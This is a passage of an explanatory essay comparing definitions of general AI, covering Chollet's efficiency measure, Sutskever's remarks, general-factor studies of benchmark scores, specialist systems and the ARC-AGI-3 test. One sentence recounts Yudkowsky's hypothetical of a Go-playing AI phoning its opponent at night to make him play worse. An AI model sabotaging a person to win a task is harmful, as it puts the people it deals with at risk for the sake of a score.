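His example is a program that stores every situation it has met along with a suitable response. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and gives the same response. This is a weak form of generalisation, and it never gets stronger, because the program's rule for judging similarity is fixed. Yet with unlimited data the program could master any video game, because every new situation would be close to one it had stored.

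The number of examples a program needs can grow very fast as controls are added. If a kiln has two controls with ten positions each, and the program needs an example of every combination, 100 examples are enough. With ten controls, it needs ten billion. The program can get that many from a simulated game, but not from a real factory.

Chollet also discusses OpenAI Five, a system that trained on 45,000 years of play in the team video game Dota 2. It beat top human players, though only in a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. This is good evidence that a system can perform very well at a task and still be brittle. It is weaker evidence for Chollet's broader view in 2019 that deep-learning systems resemble his table of stored situations. He allowed that later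 methods might generalise better.

### Degrees of generalisation

Generalisation here means handling situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet describes four degrees of it.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that involve no uncertainty | A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every line of play |
| Local, or "robustness" | New cases of a familiar task | A program that tells cats from dogs in unfamiliar photographs |
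| Broad, or "flexibility" | Unforeseen situations across a family of related tasks | A household robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | New tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | A human being |

He uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation across the tasks within human experience. He doesn't consider it reasonable to aim for universality, which would extend this to every task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe.

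Chollet's measure also requires situations to be new to both the system and its developer. He calls handling such situations developer-aware generalisation. The developer's knowledge matters because a program can succeed through its programmer's foresight. For example, an inspection program might detect a kind of crack absent from its training data because its programmer had foreseen such cracks and written a rule for them.

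### The formula

Chollet's formula expresses these ideas in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. The intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is

I = Avg over T of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

- T is a task, and the formula averages over all the tasks in the scope.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough at the task, and ω reflects how much value the person doing the measuring places on reaching it.
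- C is a curriculum, meaning the sequence of situations and feedback that the system goes through as it learns, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so unreliable learners lose marks.
- GD is generalisation difficulty. Take the shortest program that is good enough at the real task. GD is the share of it that someone would still have to supply if they already had the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.
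- P stands for priors, the share of that good-enough program that the system's starting state already provides.
- E is experience. It adds up the relevant information in each piece of training data that the system doesn't yet have, and divides the total by the length of the good-enough program.

(Chollet's prose describes GD as the share that the training program "explains", but his equation gives the share that it leaves unexplained, which is what the argument needs.)

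Perfect performance in training may not be enough. For example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". A very short rule that fits both is "true if the number is above zero". The next point, −0.1, is labeled "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet argues that preparing for an uncertain future takes extra information, which the shortest summary of the past leaves out. This doesn't really conflict with Solomonoff's preference for short programs, because his method also keeps the longer ones.

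Experience in this formula is measured as information, not hours of practice. If a fast learner needs only the first ten steps of a course and a slow one needs all hundred, only the steps each learner needed count as its experience. Relevant prior knowledge lowers the score by increasing P and by limiting GD, which can't exceed the share of the solution that the system lacked at the start.

### Fifty games or ten thousand

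Suppose two systems have to figure out a new game by playing it. Both reach the same score, but one needs 10,000 practice games and the other needs 50. A performance test would rate them equally.

To compare the two systems' efficiency, suppose the shortest good-enough program for the game is 1,000 bits long. Both systems start with 100 of those bits, and GD is 0.5 for both. Each practice game contains up to 18 bits of relevant information that the player still lacks. The fast learner absorbs all of it and has the other 900 bits after 50 games. The slow learner absorbs only about a tenth of a bit per game, so each new game contains information that it could have learned much earlier. Over 10,000 games, the information available to it adds up to almost 180,000 bits, about 180 times the length of the program.

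| System | Practice games | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | 10,000 | 0.1 | 180 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| Fast learner | 50 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fast learner with built-in knowledge | 50 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The fast learner scores about 180 times as high as the slow one. In the last row, its developers have given it 800 of the 1,000 bits, perhaps as a strategy for a very similar game. It still takes 50 games to reach the same score in the game, because it now gets only about 4 bits that it lacks from each one. It has much less to work out for itself, so its lead over the slow learner shrinks to a factor of about 36. If the developers had built in 999 bits, its score would be at most about 0.001, which is lower than the slow learner's. Counting practice games would not distinguish any of these versions.

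Nobody can do this calculation for a real system, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. The results would also depend on a reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's do. Chollet hopes for computable approximations, and meanwhile recommends a simpler way to compare systems that have similar prior knowledge and the same scope. The evaluator sets a level of skill that all of them can reach and sees which one reaches it with the least experience.

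Chollet based the ARC puzzles on this idea. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some unexplained change, and the test taker has to make the same change to a new grid. The puzzles assume only elementary counting and geometry and knowledge that people probably have from birth, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. Every puzzle is different, and Chollet kept 200 private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

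### Sutskever's 15-year-old

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also thinks that learning matters more than finished skill. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that the term AGI had "overshot the target". He said people coined it in reaction to narrow systems such as chess programs, because they wanted an AI that could do everything. Pre-training, in which a language model learns from a huge quantity of text, reinforced the idea, he said, because more of it made a model better at nearly everything at once. He said a human being is not an AGI by that standard, because people have a foundation of skills but lack an enormous amount of knowledge. They rely instead on continual learning, which means learning on the job and keeping what they learn.

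He imagines producing "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It wouldn't know very much at first. It would go off to learn programming or medicine, and its release would therefore include a period of trial and error. Patel suggested that this meant a mind that can learn every job, in contrast to the OpenAI charter's picture of one that can already do them, and Sutskever agreed. (Patel also raised the possibility that copies in different jobs could pool what they learn, which matters mostly for forecasts.)

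If humans are meant to be the model for AGI, Sutskever's remark is a good reason to define AGI by learning. It doesn't reveal anything new about people, because whether a person counts as an AGI depends on whether the term refers to doing tasks or learning them.

He also compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that current AI models were more like the first. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever replied that such people have "it", which doesn't explain the difference. The student might learn more from each hour, or might have started with more relevant knowledge after years of mathematics. Those explanations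 would lead to very different scores on Chollet's measure.

Sutskever considered prior knowledge when he compared people with machines. Evolution may have given people a lot of help with seeing and moving, which could explain why teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better method of learning than machines do. That seems reasonable but isn't conclusive, because mathematics may build on a much older sense of number and space, which Chollet considers innate.

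### Learning under pressure and learning fast

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he explains that a real system has limited memory and speed, can't fully control what happens around it, and can't predict when a new goal will arrive or how soon it must respond. For example, if an urgent order reached the filter plant at noon and had to leave by six, the controller would have to choose a firing temperature without time to test them all.

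AIXI would not qualify as intelligent under this definition because it never runs short of computing power, although it ranks highest on Legg and Hutter's scale. Wang holds that a good definition should be close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be simple. His own is simple and directs researchers towards problems that real machines have. Its requirement of scarce resources fits common usage less well, since few people would say that a mind stops being intelligent when someone gives it a faster computer. The definition also provides no scale for comparing two systems that both cope with scarcity.

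Goldfeder and colleagues recommend an ambitious learner, which they call "superhuman adaptable intelligence", and measure it by how quickly an agent gains new skills. They consider their definition closest to Chollet's, but they object to his calling such a system general and to his view that researchers should benchmark progress against people. In their view, definitions based on learning come with an obvious metric, while those based on doing require an ever-growing list of tests.

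However, speed and efficiency can rank systems in opposite orders. The system that needs 10,000 games might play one per second in a simulator and finish in less than three hours. The system that needs 50 might learn only from half-hour games against people, which would take 25 hours. The first system would then rank higher on speed. Goldfeder and colleagues would probably accept this result, because they approve of self-play and large-scale exploration in simulation. Their definition also has no deadline, so a system that needed a thousand years of training to surpass people at each task would still satisfy it, despite a very poor score for speed.

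### What a learner can build

Sometimes the quickest way to gain an ability is to build something that has it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could eventually do by building tools or other systems. He describes three forms of superintelligence: one that thinks much faster than people, one made up of many lesser minds, and one that is qualitatively smarter than people. Any of them could in time create the other two, so he regards their indirect reach as equal, though their direct reach is harder to compare. Humans would have the same indirect reach if they could eventually build any of the three.

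LeCun's complaint that people are bad at chess is about their direct reach. But people wrote the programs that beat them, so chess at that level is within their indirect reach. Under Chollet's formula, which scores a system by the programs it produces, an engineer who writes a chess program is the intelligent system and the program is the output.

Indirect reach is too generous a test of generality, though. If "eventually" has no time limit, a species that needs a thousand years to build something ranks equal to a machine that could build it in an afternoon. A useful comparison would have to include the time and materials that building takes. Chollet also notes that people become more general when they pool their efforts or use outside resources, but only by degrees, and that they still fall well short of universality.

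### Four hard cases

A vast lookup table that held a good response to every situation would pass any performance test but score zero on Chollet's measure, because its starting state contains the whole solution and leaves nothing to generalise. That seems right, but the example is a weaker objection to performance tests than it looks. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^80 possible sequences of 20 words, roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. No real table could hold a reply to each of them, so a system that replies well to messages of that length must do something cleverer than look them up.

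A newborn baby fails every performance test, but it has the capacity to learn that makes people the usual model for AGI. Its efficiency score depends on when we start counting experience. If we start at birth, everything relevant that the child learns over 15 years counts as experience. If we start at 15, the same knowledge counts as priors, and generalization difficulty (GD) is lower because the teenager already has much of the solution. A newborn can therefore score higher than the teenager it grows into. This makes some sense for a measure of the learning process, but it sounds absurd for a measure of what someone can do today.

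In Chollet's basic formula, the learner also starts each new task with nothing in memory except what was built in. He says researchers could easily extend the formula to lifelong learning. Without that extension, a person who moved from the filter plant to the hospital laundry would start there with only what they were born with. The basic formula therefore omits much of what makes adults quick to train, such as being able to read a manual and knowing whom to ask for help.

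For the same reason, a fast learner that forgets still gets full marks. Suppose a system can master any job in a week but forgets each job when it learns the next. This would be a severe disability in a person, but it might be a smaller problem in software, since the owner could save a separate copy for every job. However, separate copies would struggle with work that needs several skills at once, such as redesigning a filter in response to complaints from hospital staff. Sutskever's 15-year-old could not work this way, because it is supposed to build up knowledge as it goes.

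The last case is the machine that performs a thousand occupations from the day its owner switches it on. Its efficiency score for those occupations is close to zero because it has almost nothing left to learn, and doing them well doesn't show whether it could learn another. If it can't learn at all, its value will fall as the jobs change. If one-twentieth of the relevant knowledge went out of date each year, about half would be obsolete after 14 years. Its makers could keep updating it, but then the machine and its makers together would be doing the learning.

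### Objections to defining intelligence by learning

Chollet calls his definition a model that should be useful for research, and doesn't claim that it is the one true definition. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in gaining skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. That seems fair. Other objections concern what the definition leaves open or undervalues.

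Definitions based on learning need a scope just as much as definitions based on performance do. Chollet includes one in his formula and admits that the value of one scope over another is subjective. He chooses human tasks because he thinks they are the only ones researchers can meaningfully assess at present. Goldfeder and colleagues add tasks outside the human range that have "utility", but they don't define the word, noting only that others have proposed economic value or agreement within society. But if one system learns laboratory work in a day and negotiation in a year, and another does the reverse, nobody can say which is the better learner without deciding how much each skill counts.

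Another objection is that users buy skills, not potential. A hospital that needs a surgeon tomorrow has little use for a gifted 15-year-old. Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure when people want only the task exactly as specified. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, also argues that task success should play a slightly larger role in the definition, which would bring it closer to how people describe animals and human experts. The thousand-job machine would probably be the better purchase as long as the jobs stayed the same. But this is an argument about what to buy, and a test of current skill gives a buyer little information about how a system will handle work that nobody has yet described. Aguilera Briones points out that performance, psychologists' test batteries and skill acquisition are three different quantities rather than three estimates of one, so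 a buyer could reasonably want more than one of them.

Finally, a system may save data by using more computing power. The system that needs only 50 games might play millions of imaginary ones between them. These would not count as experience in Chollet's sense, because they contain no new information from the real game. Its score would therefore be the same however much computing power it used. His use of Kolmogorov complexity causes a related problem. A short program that searches every line of play would play chess perfectly if it had unlimited time. The shortest solution to chess is therefore barely longer than the rules, and a system that knows the rules already has nearly all of that solution, even if it plays terribly.

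Chollet recognises that information is only one thing a learner can use efficiently. He says that researchers could add computing, time, energy and risk to the formula, and that he chose information because it seemed the most useful focus for research in 2019. The right choice probably depends on the task. Practising a board game uses little except computing, so computing is the main thing to save. In the filter plant, each trial firing takes a day and may ruin a batch, so a controller that computes all night to avoid one bad firing could easily be worth the electricity.

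## Whether abilities in different domains rise together

A single system that learns many tasks has an advantage over many separate ones only if some of what it learns for one task helps with others. Suppose ten jobs each take 100 hours to learn. If nothing learned in one helps with another, learning all ten takes 1,000 hours, whether one system learns them all or ten systems learn one each. But if 70 of the 100 hours go on skills that every job requires, such as understanding instructions and working out why a plan failed, a single system needs 100 hours for the first job and 30 for each of the other nine, for a total of 370. Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance at another, and much of the disagreement about AGI is about how much transfer to expect.

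### From red cars to Go

Yudkowsky illustrates one extreme with the abilities to drive blue cars and red cars. An AI that can drive any blue car has to cope with roads and drivers it has never seen, and red cars pose the same problem, so its developers would have to add something to stop it from driving red cars. He imagines a sceptic who doubts that the ability would carry over, because no blue car is a red car and the two groups will never meet exactly the same traffic.

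Nobody believes that playing tic-tac-toe requires general AI, but some people seriously predicted that superhuman play at Go would. AlphaGo beat the best players without it. Yudkowsky notes that AlphaGo could not have phoned its opponent in the middle of the night to make him play worse the next day, because it had no knowledge of telephones, sleep or people.

Most pairs of tasks lie somewhere between these extremes. It isn't obvious, for example, how close skill at designing materials is to skill at understanding people. Yudkowsky thinks we tend to underestimate what tasks have in common. An ancient Greek would have seen little connection between captaining a ship and forging an anvil, but both involve planning in stages and correcting movements as they happen, possibly using the same parts of the brain. Since learning about the brain has made tasks look more alike, he argues, we should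 expect further discoveries to do the same and adjust our beliefs in advance. This argument seems weak, because AI research has also made some tasks look less alike. Chess and Go turned out to share much less with other thinking than many people had assumed.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In his data, marks in French and English had a correlation of 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. He proposed that a single general factor, which he called *g*, contributes to every test, alongside influences specific to each. If *g* is the only thing two tests share, then

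correlation of A with B = (correlation of A with *g*) × (correlation of B with *g*)

So if one test correlates with *g* at 0.9 and another at 0.8, they should correlate with each other at 0.72.

The pattern has held in many populations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews this research and reports that one statistical component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Factors extracted from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95.

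This doesn't prove that the brain contains a single general faculty. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that overlapping processes could produce the same pattern. Say that the mind has 1,000 small independent processes and each test draws on a random 600 of them. Any two tests will share about 360, so their scores will correlate at about 360/600, or 0.6. When *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the main component accounts for

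(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

of the variation. For ten of Thomson's tests this is 64%, although none of the 1,000 processes is general. Another theory is that abilities help one another grow, as when reading well makes it easier to learn history. A general learner doesn't need Spearman's explanation to be the right one, since a 60% overlap would save a lot of learning.

Variation among people also differs from what separates people from other animals. Yudkowsky makes the comparison with flight, where an inventor trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay in the air, and would learn little from whether some pigeons are better than others at every aspect of flying. An ability that everyone had to the same degree would not affect the correlations, because it would not make people's scores differ. Conversely, a thousand chess programs running at different speeds would probably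 show a strong general factor across openings, endgames and puzzles, though they could only play chess. Krakauer even cites evidence of a general factor in mice. Yudkowsky accepts that *g* is some evidence for general intelligence, but thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is much stronger evidence.

### One main component in AI scores

Researchers have looked for a similar factor in AI models, using benchmarks (standard tests) in place of mental tests and models in place of people. Most use principal component analysis or the related method of factor analysis. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. With five unrelated tests and plenty of models, that sum would account for only about 20% of the variation.

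Early results varied. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that a 2023 study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues found three factors: language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues found that one component accounted for about 80% of the variation among 77 models on seven benchmarks. They used their first three components to predict how larger models would do on harder tasks. Also in 2024, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation among 591 models.

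Later studies used newer models and other tests. In late 2025, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, analysed the scores behind Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single number. It found that the first component captured about half the variation and had positive weights on tests as different as graduate science, programming and computer-aided design. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor across ten benchmarks. Krakauer analysed tests of general knowledge, arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate science, and Kearns analysed 19 reasoning and language tasks.

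| Study | Models | Tests | Variation in the main component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variation the tests share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
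| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. Kearns's figure leaves out variation specific to a single test, which makes it higher. Epoch AI used more varied tests than Krakauer and had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. Still, the main component is large in every row.

Scores also correlate across subjects. On its page of benchmark correlations, Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. The median was between 0.68 and 0.79 whether or not the two tests came from the same category, such as mathematics or coding. Kearns explains that if a mathematics test predicts history scores about as well as it predicts scores on another mathematics test, the results give little reason to believe in a separate mathematical ability.

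Scores in different domains may rise together because the tests are too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes its single factor partly to a defect of current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Most pose short, self-contained problems with answers a computer can check. A factor that spans all such tests might not extend to calming an angry customer or noticing that a kiln sounds wrong.

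### Correlation without a shared ability

A more serious problem is that developers improve many skills at once. Suppose a company improves two unrelated skills through separate projects, and its yearly models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on the first and 10, 30, 50 and 70 on the second. The correlation is 1, but only because the company worked on both skills.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

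Krakauer tried to remove part of this effect by subtracting the trend over time. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the test. After he removed the trend, all ten pairs of tests were still positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.71, and the main component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. So a model that was good for its date in one subject was usually good for its date in the others. That rules out the simplest version of the objection, but a company with more money than its rivals can buy better training data in every subject in the same year, and subtracting the date doesn't correct for that.

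Kearns looked instead at model size, measured by the number of parameters, or adjustable values. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. In his basic analysis, larger models also scored higher on the dominant factor. When he added size to the analysis and replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, three smaller factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. He concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size.

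Kearns's own results weaken that conclusion. When he used the curve but left out size, the variation split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little further difference. Many models in his sample may also be near-copies. Ilić and Gignac narrowed 3,862 models from an earlier version of the same leaderboard to 591, partly to avoid this, while Kearns dropped only those with missing results.

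Abilities that rise together because of model size may still depend on a shared ability. A van with a bigger engine accelerates faster, climbs better and tows more. Correcting for engine size would weaken the correlations among the three, even though the engine is what they share. A larger network might likewise do better at many tasks because it has more capacity for work they have in common, or it might instead have room for more separate skills.

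Scores alone can't distinguish these possibilities. A more direct test would be to train a model on one domain and measure how its performance changes in another. Epoch AI suggests an easier approach: find an unusual test that models can't have been trained for, and check whether scores on it rise with general capability. It adds that outsiders don't know what models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual. The tests that attract attention are also often ones the best models do badly on, which would bias the result.

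### Uneven ability

The same data contain signs of specialisation. In Epoch AI's analysis, models scored high on a weaker second component if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised this pattern as typical of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic had concentrated on programming tasks that take many steps. It hadn't put similar effort into mathematics, so its models hadn't become exceptional there. Epoch AI regards this as slight evidence for the contingent world, and calls the component only borderline significant.

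Krakauer thinks models have become more specialised over time. On four of his tests, the main component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months and 64% among later ones. The decline may be real, but these figures are poor evidence for it. The last figure comes from only four models, which can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so the largest component would account for at least a third of the variation, and often more than half, even if the scores were random. The models had also come close to full marks on some of the tests. Krakauer notes that a test stops distinguishing models at that point, and small accidental differences then weaken the correlations.

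He also examined the correlations that remained after removing the main component. Seven of the ten became negative, with an average of −0.24, and he interprets some of them as trade-offs between kinds of skill. But most of this negative correlation is a mathematical consequence of removing the component. When five tests have nearly equal weights, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so scores above zero are offset by scores below it. That alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science (0.59), and arithmetic with programming (0.53). These correlations are more informative because they suggest that the tests fall into at least two groups.

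Far larger differences appear outside tests of this kind. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software.

| Domain | Horizon in early 2025 | Rate of improvement |
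|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | About 50–200 minutes | Doubling every 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Calculated by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |

Models have improved a great deal since then, so the differences between domains are more useful than the levels. A factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind mathematics and software. All these abilities rose, but at very different rates. Self-driving was improving so slowly that its horizon would little more than double in two years, while one that doubled every four months would grow 64-fold.

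METR warns that the estimates are noisy. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, and for some METR had only an overall score, so it had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measure also did not suit questions about videos, because longer videos were barely harder. And a short horizon doesn't always mean poor reasoning, since a system may understand a task and still fail because it lacks one ability. In one computer-use test, 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks.

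In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still describes AI abilities as "jagged" relative to human ones, and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The 2025 comparison had almost no data on management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It also relied mostly on benchmarks, which are easy to score and therefore easy to train for, so it probably understated the unevenness.

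### Harmful transfer and specialist systems

Learning one task can also make a system worse at another. Neural networks learn by making many small adjustments to their parameters, each of which reduces the error on some example. If two tasks need different values for the same parameter, their examples push it in opposite directions.

A simple controller with one temperature setting for two kinds of filter has the same problem. If one kind needs 1,200 degrees and the other 1,100, the best compromise may be 1,150, which is wrong for both. Two separate controllers would do better, and so would one controller that could detect which filter was in the kiln and had a setting for each. Harmful transfer of this sort therefore depends on the tasks, the system's spare capacity, and whether the system can distinguish the tasks. Larger models should show less of it, though they still have to divide a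 limited amount of training among their tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues cite this problem in their case for specialists. They add that species able to live in many environments are rarely the best adapted to any one of them. They also point to language models that send each piece of text through only some of their parameters, and regard this design as an admission that a uniform general system doesn't work. That seems too strong, because the selected parts usually share other layers of the network and train together as one model, so they can specialise and still benefit from common learning.

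Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind designed and trained it for that one purpose, and it greatly improved on earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either. AlphaFold shows that a machine can be extremely useful without broad ability, but it doesn't show how well a general system would do with the same protein data and the same effort from its developers.

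In language, by contrast, models trained only to predict ordinary web text overtook specialised programs on many tasks, according to Epoch AI. The difference may come from the data. Translation, summarising and answering questions all draw on the same knowledge of words and the world, so text written for one purpose helps with the others. Predicting a protein's shape has less in common with them, and AlphaFold's developers had well over 100,000 structures already measured in laboratories. A specialised program probably has the best chance of beating a general one where a task has plenty of its own data, a clear measure of success and little overlap with other tasks.

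Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. They also say that a general system might match a specialized protein model if it "internally recovers specialization". This second point makes their claim hard to test, because they could describe any successful general system as a collection of specialists. In making it, they also concede most of what a user would care about, since a hospital that buys one system for its laboratory and its laundry has little reason to mind if different parts of the network do the two jobs.

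The general factor can't settle this dispute, because the studies that found it sampled general-purpose models. AlphaFold can't take a history test, so it isn't in the data. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on Epoch's index despite being very capable in its own field. The correlations would be much weaker if researchers included specialised models and gave them zeros on the tests they can't take.

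### One core or many tools

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this question with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky holds that people rely on a limited number of algorithms for much of what they do across a huge range of tasks, so improving those algorithms would raise many abilities at once. Hanson sees a capable mind as a large collection of separate tools and a great deal of detailed knowledge. In his view, "intelligence" is a name for average performance over many mental tasks, and improving one tool usually does little to improve the others.

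Yudkowsky attributes human success to the broad learning ability that separates people from chimpanzees. Hanson, like Chollet in 2017, gives more of the credit to culture, because people can copy one another's discoveries and build on them over generations. These explanations partly overlap, because an ability to pick up almost any skill from other people would itself be a very general way of learning, even if it involved no great talent for solving problems alone.

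Language models give some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One training method and one network produced useful ability in hundreds of subjects, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. But the models needed an enormous amount of text recording what people already knew, as Hanson's emphasis on content would suggest. Epoch AI also notes that developers now invest heavily in specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries. They would have less reason to do this if a shared core accounted for most of a model's ability.

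The online essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* takes a more extreme position than either of them, arguing that general intelligence is all or nothing. It associates this idea with Yudkowsky and two other researchers, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, but says they may reject how it states the idea. Like Hassabis, the essay appeals to Turing machines. A computer either can run any program or can't, and the essay argues that people with pen and paper can likewise model any system.

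The comparison shows that all-or-nothing abilities exist, but not that intelligence is one of them, since being able to run any program doesn't make a computer good at learning. The essay also allows for a "weak" AGI whose general component has little computing power and rarely operates, so it looks from the outside like a system without one. In that case, benchmark scores could hardly count against the theory. Evidence would have to come from inside the models, and according to the essay, researchers don't yet have good enough tools to look for it.

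### Many services or one model

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a way to get general capability without a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he separates learning from competence, much as Chollet separates intelligence from skill. People learn and work with the same brain, but developers can train an AI system in one place and use the result in another.

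Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services, is a growing collection of services, each good at a limited range of tasks. Some of these services develop new ones. If there were no service for scheduling kilns, for example, a development service would produce one. The collection could then take on almost any task, although no single service could. It would be a general learner made of narrow systems.

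How well separate services work depends on how much their tasks have in common. When tasks share little, separate services lose almost nothing and avoid harmful transfer, but when tasks share a lot, each service has to learn the common part again or get it from a larger system. Work that needs several skills at once, such as redesigning a filter after complaints from a hospital, is also harder to divide, because separate services might each give good advice that doesn't fit together. Drexler expected services to coordinate and call on one another, so this difficulty is a drawback of his approach but doesn't refute it. Later developments have only partly matched his picture. Companies sell AI as many separate products, but these often run on the same large model.

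Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, drew a related distinction in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). In the task-based approach, developers train a system specifically for each task. In the generalisation-based approach, a system uses its experience of other tasks to learn new ones with little or no special training. Ngo gave language models as an early example of the second approach.

Ngo expected the task-based approach to work well where data is plentiful, but thought some important jobs, such as running a company, would require generalisation. A chess program can learn from the results of millions of games, but a chief executive's decision may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can repeat it a million times under the same conditions. A system would have to learn most of the skills for the job from shorter tasks, such as negotiating, reading accounts and predicting what people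 will do.

In practice developers combine the two approaches, training a model on a wide range of text and then on particular kinds of task. A model that later does well at accountancy may have generalised from its other training, or its developers may have paid for thousands of accountancy exercises. The score would be the same in both cases, but if the model generalises strongly, each new domain should need less specialised data than the one before. If it doesn't generalise at all, developers would have to spend as much on the twentieth domain as on the first.

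## How well current AI systems learn what they were not trained for

A test can help separate generalisation from specialised training if its tasks are unlike anything the developers prepared for. Even then, a model can succeed in more than one way. Suppose the filter plant asks a language model why its kilns keep cracking filters. The model may answer using what it learned in training, or it may work out the cause from the plant's logs and the results of two test firings it requests. The second method is in-context learning, in which the model adapts within one session using the text it is working with, called its context. This doesn't change the model itself, so next month's session starts from scratch unless someone supplies the old text. With continual learning, the model would keep what it had found out for later sessions.

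Language models have been good at recall for years. In 2026 the best ones also became very good at learning within a session, at least on one well-known test.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by Chollet, released the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026. Earlier versions used coloured-grid puzzles that Chollet designed around his theory of intelligence, but the foundation came to doubt that those puzzles still measured learning. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model translated the numbers in a grid into the colours ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the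 colour code.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, of which 110 are private. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so the games require only the basic knowledge that the earlier puzzles did, plus simple physics. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

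Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. The score depends on how many moves the player needs. For each level that a model completes, it is

level score = (median person's moves ÷ model's moves)²

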